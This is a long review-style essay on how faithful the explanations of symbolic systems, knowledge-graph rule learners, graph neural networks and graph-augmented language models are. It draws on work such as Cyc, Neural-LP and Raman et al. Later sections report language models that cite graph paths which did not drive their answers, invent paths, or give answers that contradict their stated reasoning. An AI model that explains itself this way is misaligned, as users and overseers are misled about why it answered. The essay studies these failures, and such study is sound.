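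These results concern worst cases and the work of a computer, not of a person. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, which most researchers relate to human understanding. The results also measure work relative to the size of each model, so they do not account for how large a model the task requires. For example, suppose the task is to decide whether the number of "yes" answers to 30 questions is odd. Changing any one answer changes the result, so every path through a decision tree has to include all 30 questions, and the tree has more than a billion endpoints. A neural network can do the same task with 30 hidden units and fewer than a thousand numbers. Even if the work of analyzing a tree grows slowly with its size, a tree this large can still take a lot of work.

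But a decision diagram in which branches can rejoin needs only 59 question nodes, because at each stage it has to track only whether the count so far is odd or even. The tree and the diagram are both symbolic and give the same answers, but only the diagram is readable. Knowledge graphs are different because rules can use the conclusions of other rules, a kind of inference the table does not cover.

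### Conditions that did not matter

A single path through a tree may look like an ideal explanation, because it is short and it is exactly what the program did. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, show that it often includes conditions that the decision did not depend on. The simplest case is a model that answers "yes" if either of two things is true. Suppose another bank refuses anyone who has a recent delinquency or high debt, or both:

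```
        Recent delinquency?
          /            \
        yes             no
         |               |
      Refuse         High debt?
                      /      \
                    yes       no
                     |         |
                  Refuse    Accept
```

On the path "no recent delinquency, high debt, refuse", high debt alone guarantees the refusal, so the first condition is redundant. A letter that gave both conditions as the reason would also mislead the applicant by suggesting that a recent delinquency might have led to approval.

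The path is a faithful trace because the program did check for delinquency first. But as with the age condition in MYCIN's rule about alcoholism, the trace shows that the program checked a condition, not what role the condition had in the decision. Checking debt first only moves the problem to applicants who have a delinquency but no high debt.

The paths get longer as the number of grounds for refusal grows. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves that if a model answers "yes" when at least one of m things is true, every accurate decision tree has a path with m conditions where one would be enough. If a bank had ten grounds for refusal, some applicants would get a path with ten conditions, nine of which made no difference. Even the smallest possible tree has such a path, so a better learning program can't avoid it.

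Izza and colleagues found the same thing in trees from textbooks and research papers. One tree for noughts and crosses came from a program designed to produce small, easily interpreted trees. One of its paths checks five squares, but an x in each of the two right-hand corners is enough to determine the tree's answer. In published trees of this supposedly optimal kind, between 55 and 75 per cent of the paths contained redundant conditions. On some more complex datasets, redundant conditions outnumbered the necessary ones by more than seven to one. In a medical tree, redundant conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter.

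A computer can quickly remove unnecessary conditions from a path. It checks each condition in turn and removes it if the remaining ones still rule out every path to a different answer. In the bank's tree, the only path to "accept" requires the applicant not to have high debt. The computer can therefore remove "no recent delinquency", because high debt still rules out that path. It has to keep "high debt", because removing it would open the path to "accept". This process took negligible time for all the trees that Izza and colleagues tested. Nothing more can be removed from the resulting reason, but it is not always the shortest one. Barceló and colleagues showed that finding the shortest reason is NP-complete.

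The bank could also write its policy as two rules, "IF high debt THEN refuse" and "IF recent delinquency THEN refuse". An inference engine would then report only the rule that applied. So the problem comes from how a tree divides the cases, and symbolic systems that use separate rules can avoid it, at least when the rules contain no unnecessary conditions.

### Forty years of Cyc

Cyc is an extreme example of a large symbolic system built by hand. According to Lenat and Marcus, about 50 people spent four decades writing tens of millions of statements and rules for it, almost all of them general rules of thumb, and checked each one by hand. Reading even ten million of them at ten seconds each would take one person almost 14 years of full-time work.

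Cyc started with something close to a knowledge graph, but simple graphs can't express enough. "Every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother" look alike, but all Swedes have the same king but not the same mother. Simple graphs also have trouble representing beliefs, hopes and plans, especially beliefs about what other people believe. By the late 1980s, Cyc used a much richer logic that could express all of these. General inference in such a rich language is extremely slow, so most symbolic systems use less expressive ones.

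Good general rules can keep such a system smaller. Cyc might have needed around a hundred million statements, far more than anyone would read, to record which common kinds of living things are distinct from each other, so that nothing is both a moose and a mouse. The team instead used the standard biological classification and added one easily read rule, which treats any two groups as separate unless one belongs to the other. Cyc also divides its knowledge into about 10,000 named contexts, each with its own assumptions. Jedi exist in the *Star Wars* context, for example, but not in the real-world one. A reader can therefore concentrate on one context at a time, but has to know which one applies before relying on a statement.

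To reason quickly, Cyc uses more than 1,100 specialised programs, up from 20 in 1989. One works out in advance every consequence of relations such as "is located in", so that Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way instead of following dozens of links. Others solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. Cyc also had a general theorem prover as a last resort, until Lenat's team noticed that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. They turned it off about ten years before Lenat and Marcus wrote about it, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

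This makes it harder to know what Cyc will fail to conclude. Its rules imply an enormous number of things, but it reaches only those that one of the specialised programs can find within the time allowed. A person would have to understand the programs and their time limits, as well as the rules, to predict which conclusions Cyc will miss.

When Cyc does reach a conclusion, its reasoning can be easy to follow. In an example from Lenat and Marcus, a person sees their daughter take her first step, and Cyc has to infer whether that person is smiling. Its reasoning is that a daughter is someone's child, people love their children, a first step is an important achievement, the achievements of those we love make us happy, and happy people smile. Cyc can turn its formal steps into English by filling in templates, and Lenat and Marcus call the resulting paragraphs "somewhat stilted but readable".

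But Lenat and Marcus also report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long, and they acknowledge that such long chains can lead to errors. Most of Cyc's rules are only usually true, so doubt accumulates with each step. If each of a hundred steps were right 99 per cent of the time, and the errors were independent, the whole chain would hold only about 37 per cent of the time. Each step would still look sound to a reader, who could easily become far too confident in the conclusion.

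Cyc collects arguments for and against each answer. Suppose that most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most people in Vitoria speak Basque, and that Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Cyc gives priority to the more specific argument and answers that Fred speaks Basque. To judge that answer, a reader also needs to see the rejected argument and the rule for choosing between the two, which makes the explanation longer.

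The many steps in a long argument can also be useful. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc searched for causal chains that might explain statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases. One chain took about ten steps from a mutation to early osteoporosis, by way of a protein and its effect on bone. The intermediate steps in such chains usually led to predictions that the correlation alone would not have provided, such as slightly raised levels of active vitamin D, and researchers could check these in the patient database.

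This account comes from Cyc's creator, Lenat, and a co-author who shares his enthusiasm for explicit knowledge. Their figures for Cyc's size are probably reliable, since the company would know what it had built. But calling Cyc readable is a judgement about whether other people can read it, and a system's creator is badly placed to make that judgement.

### Finding out whether people understand

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) offers a way to test such judgements. Researchers can vary the number of features a model uses, or whether people see its inner workings, and then measure whether people can predict the model's output, how far they depart from its advice, and whether they notice its mistakes. The paper treats interpretability itself as something researchers can't adjust or measure directly.

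Measuring these separately is useful because an explanation may help with one and not another. Anyone who sees the first bank's table of points can calculate an applicant's score exactly, but they may not notice when the score is a bad guide, for example because the delinquency on file belongs to someone else with the same name. They may be so busy adding up the points that they never question the file. Someone who sees only the word "refuse" can't calculate the score, but might examine the application without that distraction. Arguments about logic or computational difficulty can't show which effect is stronger in practice.

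Researchers also need to vary the number of features and the visibility of the model independently. If they compared a visible model with two features and a hidden model with eight, they could not tell whether people did better with the first because they could see how it worked or because it had fewer features. They need to test all four combinations. The models should also make the same predictions, for the same reason that a graph and a network should do the same task.

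Researchers could run a similar experiment on large graphs. They could give people who had never worked on Cyc some of its arguments, some ten steps long and others a hundred, with one false premise hidden in half of them. Other participants would see only the conclusions. If seeing the full argument helped people find errors at ten steps but not at a hundred, the length would probably be the reason. Asking participants how clear they found the arguments would be easier, but as Jacovi and Goldberg warned, people's ratings mostly measure whether an explanation is plausible.

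## Do rules extracted from a trained model match what the model does?

MYCIN and Cyc ran the same rules they showed to users, but many programs that learn from a knowledge graph make predictions with numerical weights learned in training. A separate procedure turns those weights into if-then rules for people to read. Since the program doesn't run these rules, someone has to check that they match its predictions.

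These programs mostly do knowledge graph completion, predicting facts that are missing from a graph. An influential example is Neural-LP, which Yang, Yang and Cohen introduced in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (2017). It learns both the form of the rules and their weights through gradual adjustment, as in training a neural network. The paper also shows how to display the trained model as rules. Tena Cucala and colleagues found that those rules can be both unsound and incomplete because of how the model adds up evidence.

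### How Neural-LP scores a missing fact

Suppose the flight graph marks some pairs of cities as "well connected", and the model has to work out which other pairs should have the same mark. Neural-LP uses chain rules, in which each condition starts where the previous one ended:

*IF x has a flight to y, and y has a flight to z, THEN x is well connected to z.*

To decide whether Arica is well connected to Lima, the model goes through four steps:

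1. It gives each relation a weight at each step of the chain. Say that "flight" has a weight of 1 at one step and 0.5 at the other.
2. It multiplies the weights along a path. The path from Arica to Santiago to Lima gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
3. It adds up the results for all the paths between the two cities, using every chain up to a maximum length.
4. It predicts the fact if the total is above a threshold.

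A second set of weights controls the length of the chains and goes into the same products. In short:

score(x, z) = Σ_r w_r × n_r(x, z)

Here w_r is the product of the weights for chain r, and n_r(x, z) is the number of paths from x to z that match that chain.

To print the rules, a computer calculates w_r for every possible chain and keeps those whose weight is above a second threshold, which the user chooses. This procedure doesn't use the data, so the printed rules contain nothing corresponding to n_r, the number of paths.

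### One stopover or two

Tena Cucala and colleagues built a small counterexample, restated here with flights. Only the chain above has a nonzero weight, which is 0.5, and the model makes a prediction only when the score is above 0.75. If the only route from Arica to Lima is through Santiago, the score is 0.5 and the model predicts nothing. If there is also a route through Iquique, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, and the model predicts that Arica is well connected to Lima.

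| Routes from Arica to Lima | Score | Does the model predict the fact? | Do rules printed above 0.75 derive it? | Do rules printed above 0.4 derive it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through Santiago | 0.5 | No | No | Yes |
| Through Santiago and through Iquique | 1.0 | Yes | No | Yes |

With a printing threshold of 0.75, the computer prints no rules, so the rule set misses the prediction in the second row. With a threshold of 0.4, it prints the two-step rule, which wrongly derives the fact in the first row. The rules are always sound if the printing threshold is at least as high as the prediction threshold, because a single match of any printed rule is then enough for the model to make the prediction. But in this example, no threshold makes the rules both sound and complete.

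No set of ordinary rules is faithful to this model, so a better extraction procedure would not help. A faithful set would have to derive from the four flights in the second row that Arica is well connected to Lima. Replacing Iquique with Santiago in all four facts leaves only the two flights in the first row. (If a rule mentions Iquique by name, the same argument works with a stopover that no rule mentions.) Any rule that matched the four flights still matches, because an ordinary rule cannot require two of its variables to stand for different cities. The rules therefore derive the same conclusion from the two flights, but the model predicts nothing from them.

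A richer rule language can describe this model with a rule that has two stopovers, y and w, and the extra condition that they are different. But if the chain had a weight of 0.001 instead of 0.5, the rule would need 751 stopovers and 281,625 conditions to ensure that no two were the same.

The mismatch was also large in practice. Tena Cucala and colleagues trained Neural-LP on 12 benchmark datasets, four each from Freebase, a general collection of facts; NELL, a collection gathered from the web by a program; and WordNet, a database of relations between English words. They used the same threshold for printing rules as for prediction, which guarantees that the rules are sound, and measured what share of the model's predictions the rules derived. The rules often derived less than 3 per cent of the predictions on the Freebase and NELL datasets, and typically between 5 and 30 per cent on the WordNet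 datasets. The highest figure was 54 per cent, at the lowest threshold they tried.

This happens because most rules have very small weights. With chains of up to three steps, a rule's weight is the product of seven numbers, most of them below 0.5, and 0.5 to the seventh power is about 0.008. Few rules can pass a threshold of 0.01 on their own, but many weak paths can pass it together. Someone who read every printed rule would therefore still not know why the model made most of its predictions.

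### Replacing the sum with a maximum

Tena Cucala and colleagues proposed to fix this by taking the largest value wherever Neural-LP adds. The score is then the highest weight among the chains that have at least one matching path. A second stopover doesn't change the score, since the larger of 0.5 and 0.5 is still 0.5.

With the same threshold for prediction and printing, the extracted rules are now faithful. If a printed rule matches, the model's score is at least that rule's weight, which is above the threshold, so the model predicts the fact. Conversely, if the model predicts a fact, its score equals the weight of one chain with a matching path. That weight is above the threshold, so the computer has printed the chain's rule, and the rule derives the fact. Neither argument depends on the dataset, so both hold for every dataset, as the definition requires.

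On the same 12 benchmarks, the repaired model performed about as well as the original and took about as long to train. It is less expressive, because it cannot learn that two stopovers make a good connection when one does not. The similar results suggest that these benchmarks seldom depend on that kind of counting, but results might differ on a task that does. The thresholds that worked best for the repaired model were very low, typically around 0.00001. A faithful rule set may therefore include a great many rules with tiny weights, and a reader would face the same problems of size as with large hand-built systems.

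### What other rule learners check

Researchers had usually judged extracted rules by reading them. Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019) refined Neural-LP in *DRUM* and asked people to read down each system's ranked list of rules until they found a mistake. For both "wife" and "son", two of Neural-LP's top three rules were wrong. One of the wrong rules for "son" was that B is A's son if B is A's brother. Neural-LP builds a rule's weight from the weights of its parts, and this rule had a high weight because it shared a condition with the best rule for "son".

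Such a test shows whether the rules are true of families, not whether they describe the model. The word "sound" can cause the same confusion. *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics* (2022) calls a rule sound if its conclusions are right often enough in the data, whether or not a trained model makes the same predictions.

Researchers have since adapted DRUM so that its rules are faithful too, but newer systems still use rough methods to extract rules. *GLIDR* (2025) learns rules that can branch instead of following a single chain. To extract a rule, it keeps the most heavily weighted options for each condition, but no single way of choosing them worked best for all rules. One extracted rule for "niece" seemed to be halfway between a rule about uncles and one about aunts.

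### Rules from graph neural networks

In a graph neural network, some weights are usually negative, which makes sound rules even harder to find. A common type called R-GCN adds up the neighbours' numbers, with separate weights for each relation. An R-GCN that predicts return flights might add 0.9 for an outward flight, subtract 0.01 for each museum in the departure city, and require a total of at least 0.5. The rule "IF x has a flight to y, THEN y has a flight to x" then fails for any departure city with more than 40 museums. Adding conditions doesn't help, because an ordinary rule can't require that a city lacks something, so even a longer rule fails on a dataset with enough museums.

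In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) searched the weights of trained R-GCNs for ways to push a score down like this. In the models trained in the standard way, they found one for every kind of fact the models could predict, which proves that no ordinary rule was sound for any of these models. This was true even on a WordNet dataset that they had filled with the consequences of very simple rules, where the network was right 99.66 per cent of the time.

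That proof may rely on datasets that would never occur in practice, and a rule that fails only for cities with hundreds of museums can still work well for other cities. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argued that one counterexample proves little about an explanation. But the result shows that a network can reach near-perfect accuracy without learning the rule behind its data.

If engineers set every negative weight to zero after each training step, new facts can only raise a score or leave it unchanged. A computer can then easily check a rule by running the model on the smallest datasets that satisfy the rule's conditions. If the model makes the rule's prediction on all of them, it will also do so on any larger dataset that satisfies the conditions, so the rule is sound. On the WordNet datasets built from simple rules, between 98 and 100 per cent of those rules became sound, and accuracy hardly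 changed or rose slightly. But on a dataset where some of the underlying rules contained NOT, accuracy fell from 89 to 67 per cent, and only 52 per cent of the rules without NOT were sound.

*Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) extends this approach to networks that use a separate formula to score a possible edge from the numbers at its two ends. It proves that some classes of these networks always have a finite, faithful rule set. In networks that take the maximum over a node's neighbours, 40 to 92 per cent of the rules planted in the data were sound.

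The proof also reveals a limit of these maximum-based networks. If the two-step rule about connections is sound for one of them, then so is a much looser rule:

*IF x has a flight to somewhere, and somewhere has a flight to z, THEN x is well connected to z.*

The two "somewheres" can be different cities because the network summarises the surroundings of x and z separately and cannot detect whether they share a stopover. For the same reason, a network of this type that applied our rule about domestic flights would also have to classify the flight from Santiago to Lima as domestic, since each city is in *some* country.

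Sound rules can reveal faults that a single accuracy figure does not. In one of the 2025 experiments, an average of 970 of the 980 possible one-condition rules were sound. The network had learned to classify almost everything as true, so it found all the true facts in the test, but nearly half of its positive answers were wrong.

Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, studied networks that average over a node's neighbours, again without negative weights. For some of these networks, no set of rules in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some", is faithful. One such network labels a node if at least half of its neighbours have the label. Even so, describing a node's surroundings in detail always gives a sound rule for a single prediction. On artificial data about universities, these rules had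 25 conditions on average. Rules of a simpler form could explain all but about 22 of 1,990 correct predictions, and using them where possible cut the average to 11 conditions. On three other datasets, though, they found almost no sound rules of the simpler form, even though one of the three had been generated from simple rules and the network was 100 per cent accurate on it.

Some of the sound rules were absurd. One had no conditions and labelled everything a publication, although the networks trained on the university data were right 91.5 per cent of the time. Publications in that data have no incoming links, so the network had to classify them as publications without any. Extra links could not lower a score, so it also classified everything else as a publication.

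### Explaining one prediction at a time

For many completion models, nobody has a practical way to extract faithful rules. To look for the facts behind a single prediction, researchers instead use a post-hoc explainer, a separate program that runs after the model gives its output. Lonardi and colleagues tested four explainers on an embedding model, which represents each node and relation as a list of numbers and uses these lists to score possible facts. They took 50 predictions that the model had ranked first, removed the facts each explainer had selected, and retrained the model.

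Depending on the explainer, between 72 and 96 per cent of the predictions stayed in first place. The most effective explainer, Kelpie, removed almost four facts per prediction on average, while the others removed one. The explainers may have picked the wrong facts, or the graph may have contained other facts that supported the same prediction, as with the two chains that show that the flight from Arica is domestic. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, but in most cases a user would have been wrong to think that the prediction depended on the listed facts.

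Mean reciprocal rank, the usual summary of such tests, can also mislead. It is the average of 1 divided by each fact's rank, so first place counts as 1 and fourth place as 0.25. Lonardi and colleagues imagine two facts that both start in second place. One explainer moves both to third, which gives a score of 0.33. Another leaves one in second place and moves the other to fourth, which gives 0.38. A lower score is better here, so the first explainer looks more effective, even though both moved the facts by two places in total.

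The opposite test keeps the facts in the explanation and removes all the others. An embedding model can learn almost nothing from a handful of facts, so Kelpie instead adds those facts to other nodes and checks whether the model then makes the same prediction about those nodes. But this only works for facts that mention the subject of the prediction. If the model places Paris in Europe because of a path through Île-de-France and France, Kelpie's test can identify only the first link, from Paris to Île-de-France.

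Some graph neural networks can run on a small part of a graph without retraining, so researchers can do this test directly. *RAW-Explainer* (Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah, 2025) tests NBFNet, a network that learns to search for paths from the node in the question to possible answers. The explainer chose between 25 and 1,000 edges, and NBFNet ranked the possible answers using only those edges. On WordNet data, the mean reciprocal rank of the right answer was 0.455 with 25 edges and 0.521 with 1,000, compared with about 0.55 for the whole graph on a different set of questions. On the denser Freebase data, the corresponding figures were 0.117, 0.299 and about 0.42.

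These scores are less impressive when compared with those of a random walk, which starts at the node in the question and collects edges without using the network. On the WordNet data, the random walk scored 0.384 with 25 edges and 0.515 with 1,000. For another path-based network, RED-GNN, it beat the new explainer with 25 edges, by 0.391 to 0.339. Such a method cannot explain how the network reaches its answers, so the test must largely measure how well a method finds a useful part of the graph.

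Kubo and colleagues therefore also measured fidelity to the network. For each question, they calculated 1 divided by the right answer's rank, both with the whole graph and with the explanation alone, and averaged the differences between the two. A lower result means a closer match. On the WordNet data, explanations with 1,000 edges matched the network less closely than those with 50 (0.181 against 0.126), although the right answers ranked higher on average with 1,000. This can happen because the measure also counts questions that the network answers better with less of the graph.

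Another difficulty is that a small piece of a graph is unlike anything the network saw in training. When Kubo and colleagues removed a random tenth of the edges from the NELL graph, NBFNet's score fell from 0.462 to 0.130. It seems unlikely that so few edges contained most of the reasons for its answers, so much of the drop probably came from the unfamiliar graph. They trained a second network on graphs with missing edges, and its score fell only from 0.472 to 0.455. They then used networks trained this way to guide the search for explanations, which makes the search more stable. But the choice of facts then depends partly on a second model, which may not use the same information as the first.

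## When a neural model consults a knowledge graph, do the paths it shows drive its answers?

Some question-answering systems look up facts in a knowledge graph, use a neural network to produce an answer, and display a chain of those facts beside it. The network may have used the chain, something it learned in training, or both. The chain therefore may not show how the network reached its answer, even though it looks just like an inference engine's trace and seems to make a separate explainer unnecessary.

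### How a path gets onto the screen

One question in a test of everyday knowledge concerns James, who wanted to be more personal and so chose not to print his cards. What type of cards did he choose instead? One possible answer is "handwritten". Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, describe how a typical system of the time would deal with it:

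1. The system finds the concepts in the question and in one possible answer, such as "print" and "handwritten", and takes the facts that connect them from the graph.
2. One network turns the text of the question and the answer into a list of numbers.
3. A second network turns the facts into another list. It gives each path a weight, called attention, and combines the paths in proportion to their weights.
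4. A third network reads both lists and scores the answer.
5. The system repeats this for every possible answer, picks the one with the highest score, and can display the path with the most attention.

Here the path might be "print – antonym – handwritten". Its weight shows how much it contributed to the graph's list of numbers, compared with the other paths. But the network that scores the answer also uses a separate list for the text, and may rely almost entirely on that one. So a path can get nearly all the attention and have no effect on the answer.

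### Corrupting every edge

Raman and colleagues trained such models with the true graph, froze their weights, corrupted every edge in the graph and tested the models again. They reasoned that if a model uses facts as people do, it should perform worse when the facts stop making sense.

For the questions about everyday knowledge, they used ConceptNet, a graph of common concepts, and corrupted it in five ways. Four were simple, such as swapping relations between edges or deleting all but ten edges. For the fifth, they trained a policy, a program that learned by trial and error which relations to replace. It could choose only replacements that made an edge implausible, and its reward depended on how well the frozen model still answered. To measure the damage, another program rated how likely each edge was to belong in the true graph, from 0 to 1. The true graph itself averaged 0.94 because the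 rating program was imperfect.

These are the results for one of the two models they tested, called MHGRN, on two sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Graph during the test | CommonsenseQA (% right) | Similarity to true graph | OpenBookQA (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True graph | 57.2 | 0.94 | 68.0 |
| Relations swapped between edges | 53.4 | 0.83 | 67.3 |
| Relations replaced with the least plausible ones | 52.2 | 0.33 | 67.6 |
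| Edges moved to other concepts | 52.2 | 0.51 | 67.0 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 51.0 | 0.93 | 67.6 |
| Relations replaced by the trained policy | 55.5 | 0.31 | 67.7 |
| No graph (a model that reads only text) | 53.4 | – | 62.0 |

On CommonsenseQA, the true graph raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points. With the policy's graph, which was mostly nonsense, the model kept a little over half of that gain. The simple corruptions erased the whole gain. On OpenBookQA, no corruption made much difference, and the model did almost as well with ten edges as with the whole graph.

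Raman and colleagues ran the same kind of test on systems that recommend music and films. They measured the chance that a system would rank something the person had engaged with above something they had not, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Changing the relations moved this figure by at most about 0.2 points across the four combinations of system and dataset. One music recommender, KGCN, scored 56.0 per cent with the true graph and 55.9 when each item had random neighbours. If KGCN gave an album's connection to another as its reason for recommending it, the user would have little reason to believe that connection mattered. Deleting nearly all the edges did remove the benefit of the graph. The other recommender, RippleNet, got worse when edges led to the wrong items, so its rankings depended on the connections, though hardly on the names of the relations.

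Recommenders still show such paths to users. *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys recommenders that combine text, images and sound. It lists the field's unsolved problems, including the lack of a common standard for checking whether explanations are faithful.

### Would people have found the paths useful?

Three people rated the paths that MHGRN weighted most heavily, using 30 questions it had answered correctly. With the true graph, readability averaged about 0.36 out of 1 on both CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. Usefulness averaged 0.08 on CommonsenseQA and 0.11 on OpenBookQA. The raters agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance.

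These averages are too harsh because the raters saw a path for every possible answer, not only the one the model chose. A path to a wrong answer should look irrelevant. CommonsenseQA has five choices per question, so if every path to a wrong choice had scored zero, the paths to the right ones would have averaged about 0.41, the highest average the data allow. That is still poor for something offered as an explanation.

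### What the corrupted graphs can show

The model may still have used its graph despite the policy's success, because the policy searched for replacements that kept the model accurate. It changed only the names of relations, so the same concepts remained connected, and it may have found names that are absurd to a person but have a similar effect on the frozen network. In one example, "print – antonym – handwritten" became "print – not desires – handwritten". Connections alone weren't enough on CommonsenseQA, since the simple replacement of relations also preserved them and the gain disappeared. The model was using something about the relations there other than what their names mean to a reader.

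OpenBookQA needs a different explanation. When Raman and colleagues replaced all the graph's numbers with zeros, MHGRN still scored 66.4 per cent, keeping 4.4 points of its 6-point lead over the text-only model. Most of that lead therefore did not come from facts in the graph. Perhaps training with the extra network made the model better at reading text. Whatever the reason, a higher score with a graph than without one does not show that a system uses the graph's facts.

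Raman and colleagues also note that the original graph contains mistakes, which changing a relation can accidentally correct, and that tolerating a noisy graph can be an advantage. I would add that accuracy is an average, so a model could get different questions right with each graph and keep the same score. These figures might therefore understate how much the path matters to individual answers. Testing that requires comparing the answers one by one, as several later experiments on language models did.

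### Language models that plan, search and cite

A large language model can read facts from a graph as ordinary text, then write an answer and an explanation. *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) splits the work into three stages. When asked who Alice's child is, the model first writes a plan, "married to, then father of". A search program follows the plan through the graph and finds that Alice is married to Bob, who is the father of Charlie. The model then reads the question and this path and answers "Charlie".

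The paths clearly affect the answers on average. Luo and colleagues measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a system finds more of the right answers and gives fewer wrong ones. On WebQSP, a standard set of questions about a graph of 126 million facts, the system scored 0.71 with planned paths, 0.50 with none and 0.35 with random ones. On a harder set, it scored 0.56 with planned paths and did slightly better with random paths (0.38) than with none (0.34).

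In one of their own examples, the cited path does not fully explain the model's answer. The question was which stadium is home to the team that won the 1946 World Series. The search found two paths with exactly the same relations, both going through the St. Louis Cardinals, one to Busch Stadium and the other to Roger Dean Stadium. The model correctly answered "Busch Stadium" and cited the first path as its reason. Since the same relations also lead to Roger Dean Stadium, something else must have decided between them, most likely what the model had learned about baseball in training, which the explanation does not mention.

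In *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the language model searches the graph itself. At each step it scores the relations leading out of the current nodes, keeps the best three paths, and evaluates whether they contain enough information to answer. This raised GPT-4's accuracy on the harder questions from 46 per cent to almost 70. But the model can also supply part of the answer from its training. For a question about Australia's majority party, it followed a path from Canberra to Australia to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, then filled in his party itself. If three rounds of searching don't find enough information, the model answers from training alone.

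A path can still help people find mistakes. Sun and colleagues describe a wrong answer about a baseball team's spring training stadium. The path led to a fact in the graph that gave the stadium's old name, so a user could correct that fact.

Some language models also invent paths. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by restricting which words the model can write. A program first lists every path of up to two steps from the things mentioned in the question and stores the paths in a tree, grouped by how they begin. While the model writes a path, it can use only words that continue one of the stored paths. If it has written "JaMarcus Russell – place of birth", it can continue only with the place recorded in the graph. After completing the path, the model writes its proposed answer without this restriction. A second language model then reads ten paths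 with their proposed answers and gives the final answer.

### Existence, support and influence

Luo and colleagues report that 100 per cent of this system's reasoning is faithful, by which they mean that the path exists in the graph. The restriction guarantees this. Someone who reads a path as an explanation expects it to support the answer too, so that accepting its facts gives good reason to accept the conclusion. They also expect the path to have influenced the answer, so that a different path could have led to a different one.

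A correct answer can come with a path that exists in the graph but does not support the answer. When asked who the historian Niall Ferguson's wife is, the restricted system gave the right name and a real path, from Ferguson to a child and from the child to its other parent. That path does not establish that the parents are married.

Without the restriction, the model wrote that JaMarcus Russell, an American football player, was born in Tampa, and then answered correctly that he comes from Mobile, Alabama. This path isn't in the graph and doesn't support the answer, so it's hard to see how it could have led the model to Mobile. Such cases were common. On the harder questions, removing the restriction barely changed the share of right answers, but only 48.1 per cent of those given without it came with a real path. If the model could do so well with made-up paths, it may not have needed the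 real ones either.

A path can also influence an answer without supporting it. In *KGRAG-Ex*, Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues (2025) remove parts of a path and ask the language model again. In their main example, a medical question describes a baby whose missing kidneys caused a lack of amniotic fluid, which in turn caused underdeveloped lungs, and asks what doctors call such a pattern. The system found a path through "persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn", a condition linked to both the lungs and the fluid, and answered "an association". When the researchers removed that condition, the answer changed to "a sequence", the correct term for a chain of defects with a single cause.

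The system presents this condition to the user as the most important one for answering the question. It did have the most influence, but it led the model to a wrong answer. The example also shows that these tests can be sensitive to exactly what is removed. Removing only the relation "has risk factor" changed the answer, but removing the whole fact that contained it did not. The model may have been reacting to a broken sentence rather than to the loss of information.

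Many scores that seem to measure how much a graph influences a model's answers measure something else. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) calculates "evidence faithfulness" as the share of cited facts that appear in the graph the model received, which doesn't show whether those facts affected the answer. *KG-TRACES* (2025) goes further by having a model tag each reasoning step as taken from the graph or inferred. To check the tags, a second language model judges whether the supplied paths support each claim. A claim can pass this check even if the first model would have made it without any paths.

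A model's answer may not even match the reasoning written beside it. *PertReason* (2026), a benchmark about how cells respond to changes such as drugs, found that models given paths from a biological graph often produced answers that disagreed with the stated mechanism. Further training reduced the number of right answers with wrong reasons.

### Removing the cited facts

Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026), in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, directly tested whether the nodes an agent cites influence its answers. They had the agent, a language model that can call search tools, answer questions by exploring a graph and cite the nodes it relied on. They excluded questions the model could answer without any lookup, which left 25. Then they deleted the cited nodes and ran the agent again.

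Deleting the nodes the model cited changed its answer in 76 per cent of cases and reduced the number of right answers from 19 to 9. Deleting the same number of other items at random changed about 31 per cent of the answers, and the number right rose to 21 on average. The cited facts therefore mattered to the model's answers. Some of the changes after random deletions probably reflect ordinary variation between runs, so the gap between the two percentages is a better measure of the cited nodes' effect than the 76 per cent alone.

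The agent visited about 12 nodes per question and cited about two. To test whether the cited nodes were enough, Terrenzi and colleagues deleted all the other nodes. The standard agent then got 17 questions right, nearly as many as before. But a version that had to submit its evidence before answering fell from 20 right to 7, so requiring a model to name its evidence first evidently does not make that evidence complete.

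They conclude that nodes the agent visited but did not cite also shape its answers. The most direct test of this is less convincing. Deleting those nodes changed 32 per cent of the standard agent's answers, almost the same share as deleting items at random, although accuracy fell slightly instead of rising. With 25 questions, one or two answers can make that difference. An agent may also need the uncited nodes to reach the evidence without basing its answers on them.

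### Supplying the wrong graph

Deleting a path removes information, so a model may fail because it lacks what it needs to answer. Giving the model a path that leads to a different answer is a better test of whether it follows the graph or its training.

Canedo tested six commercial language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 125 questions, each accompanied by 50 facts. In one condition, the facts belonged to a different question. When the prompt also invited the models to use their own knowledge, their F1 score fell from 0.627 with the right facts to 0.231 with the wrong ones. With the wrong facts, they scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the others. The models did not signal that the facts were irrelevant.

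The instructions made a large difference. When instructed to use only the facts provided, the models scored 0.005 with the wrong facts, even though they had learned many of the answers in training. Such an instruction can therefore stop a model from answering purely from memory. But when the right facts are present, the model could still use what it learned in training to pick out the answer, as in the stadium example.

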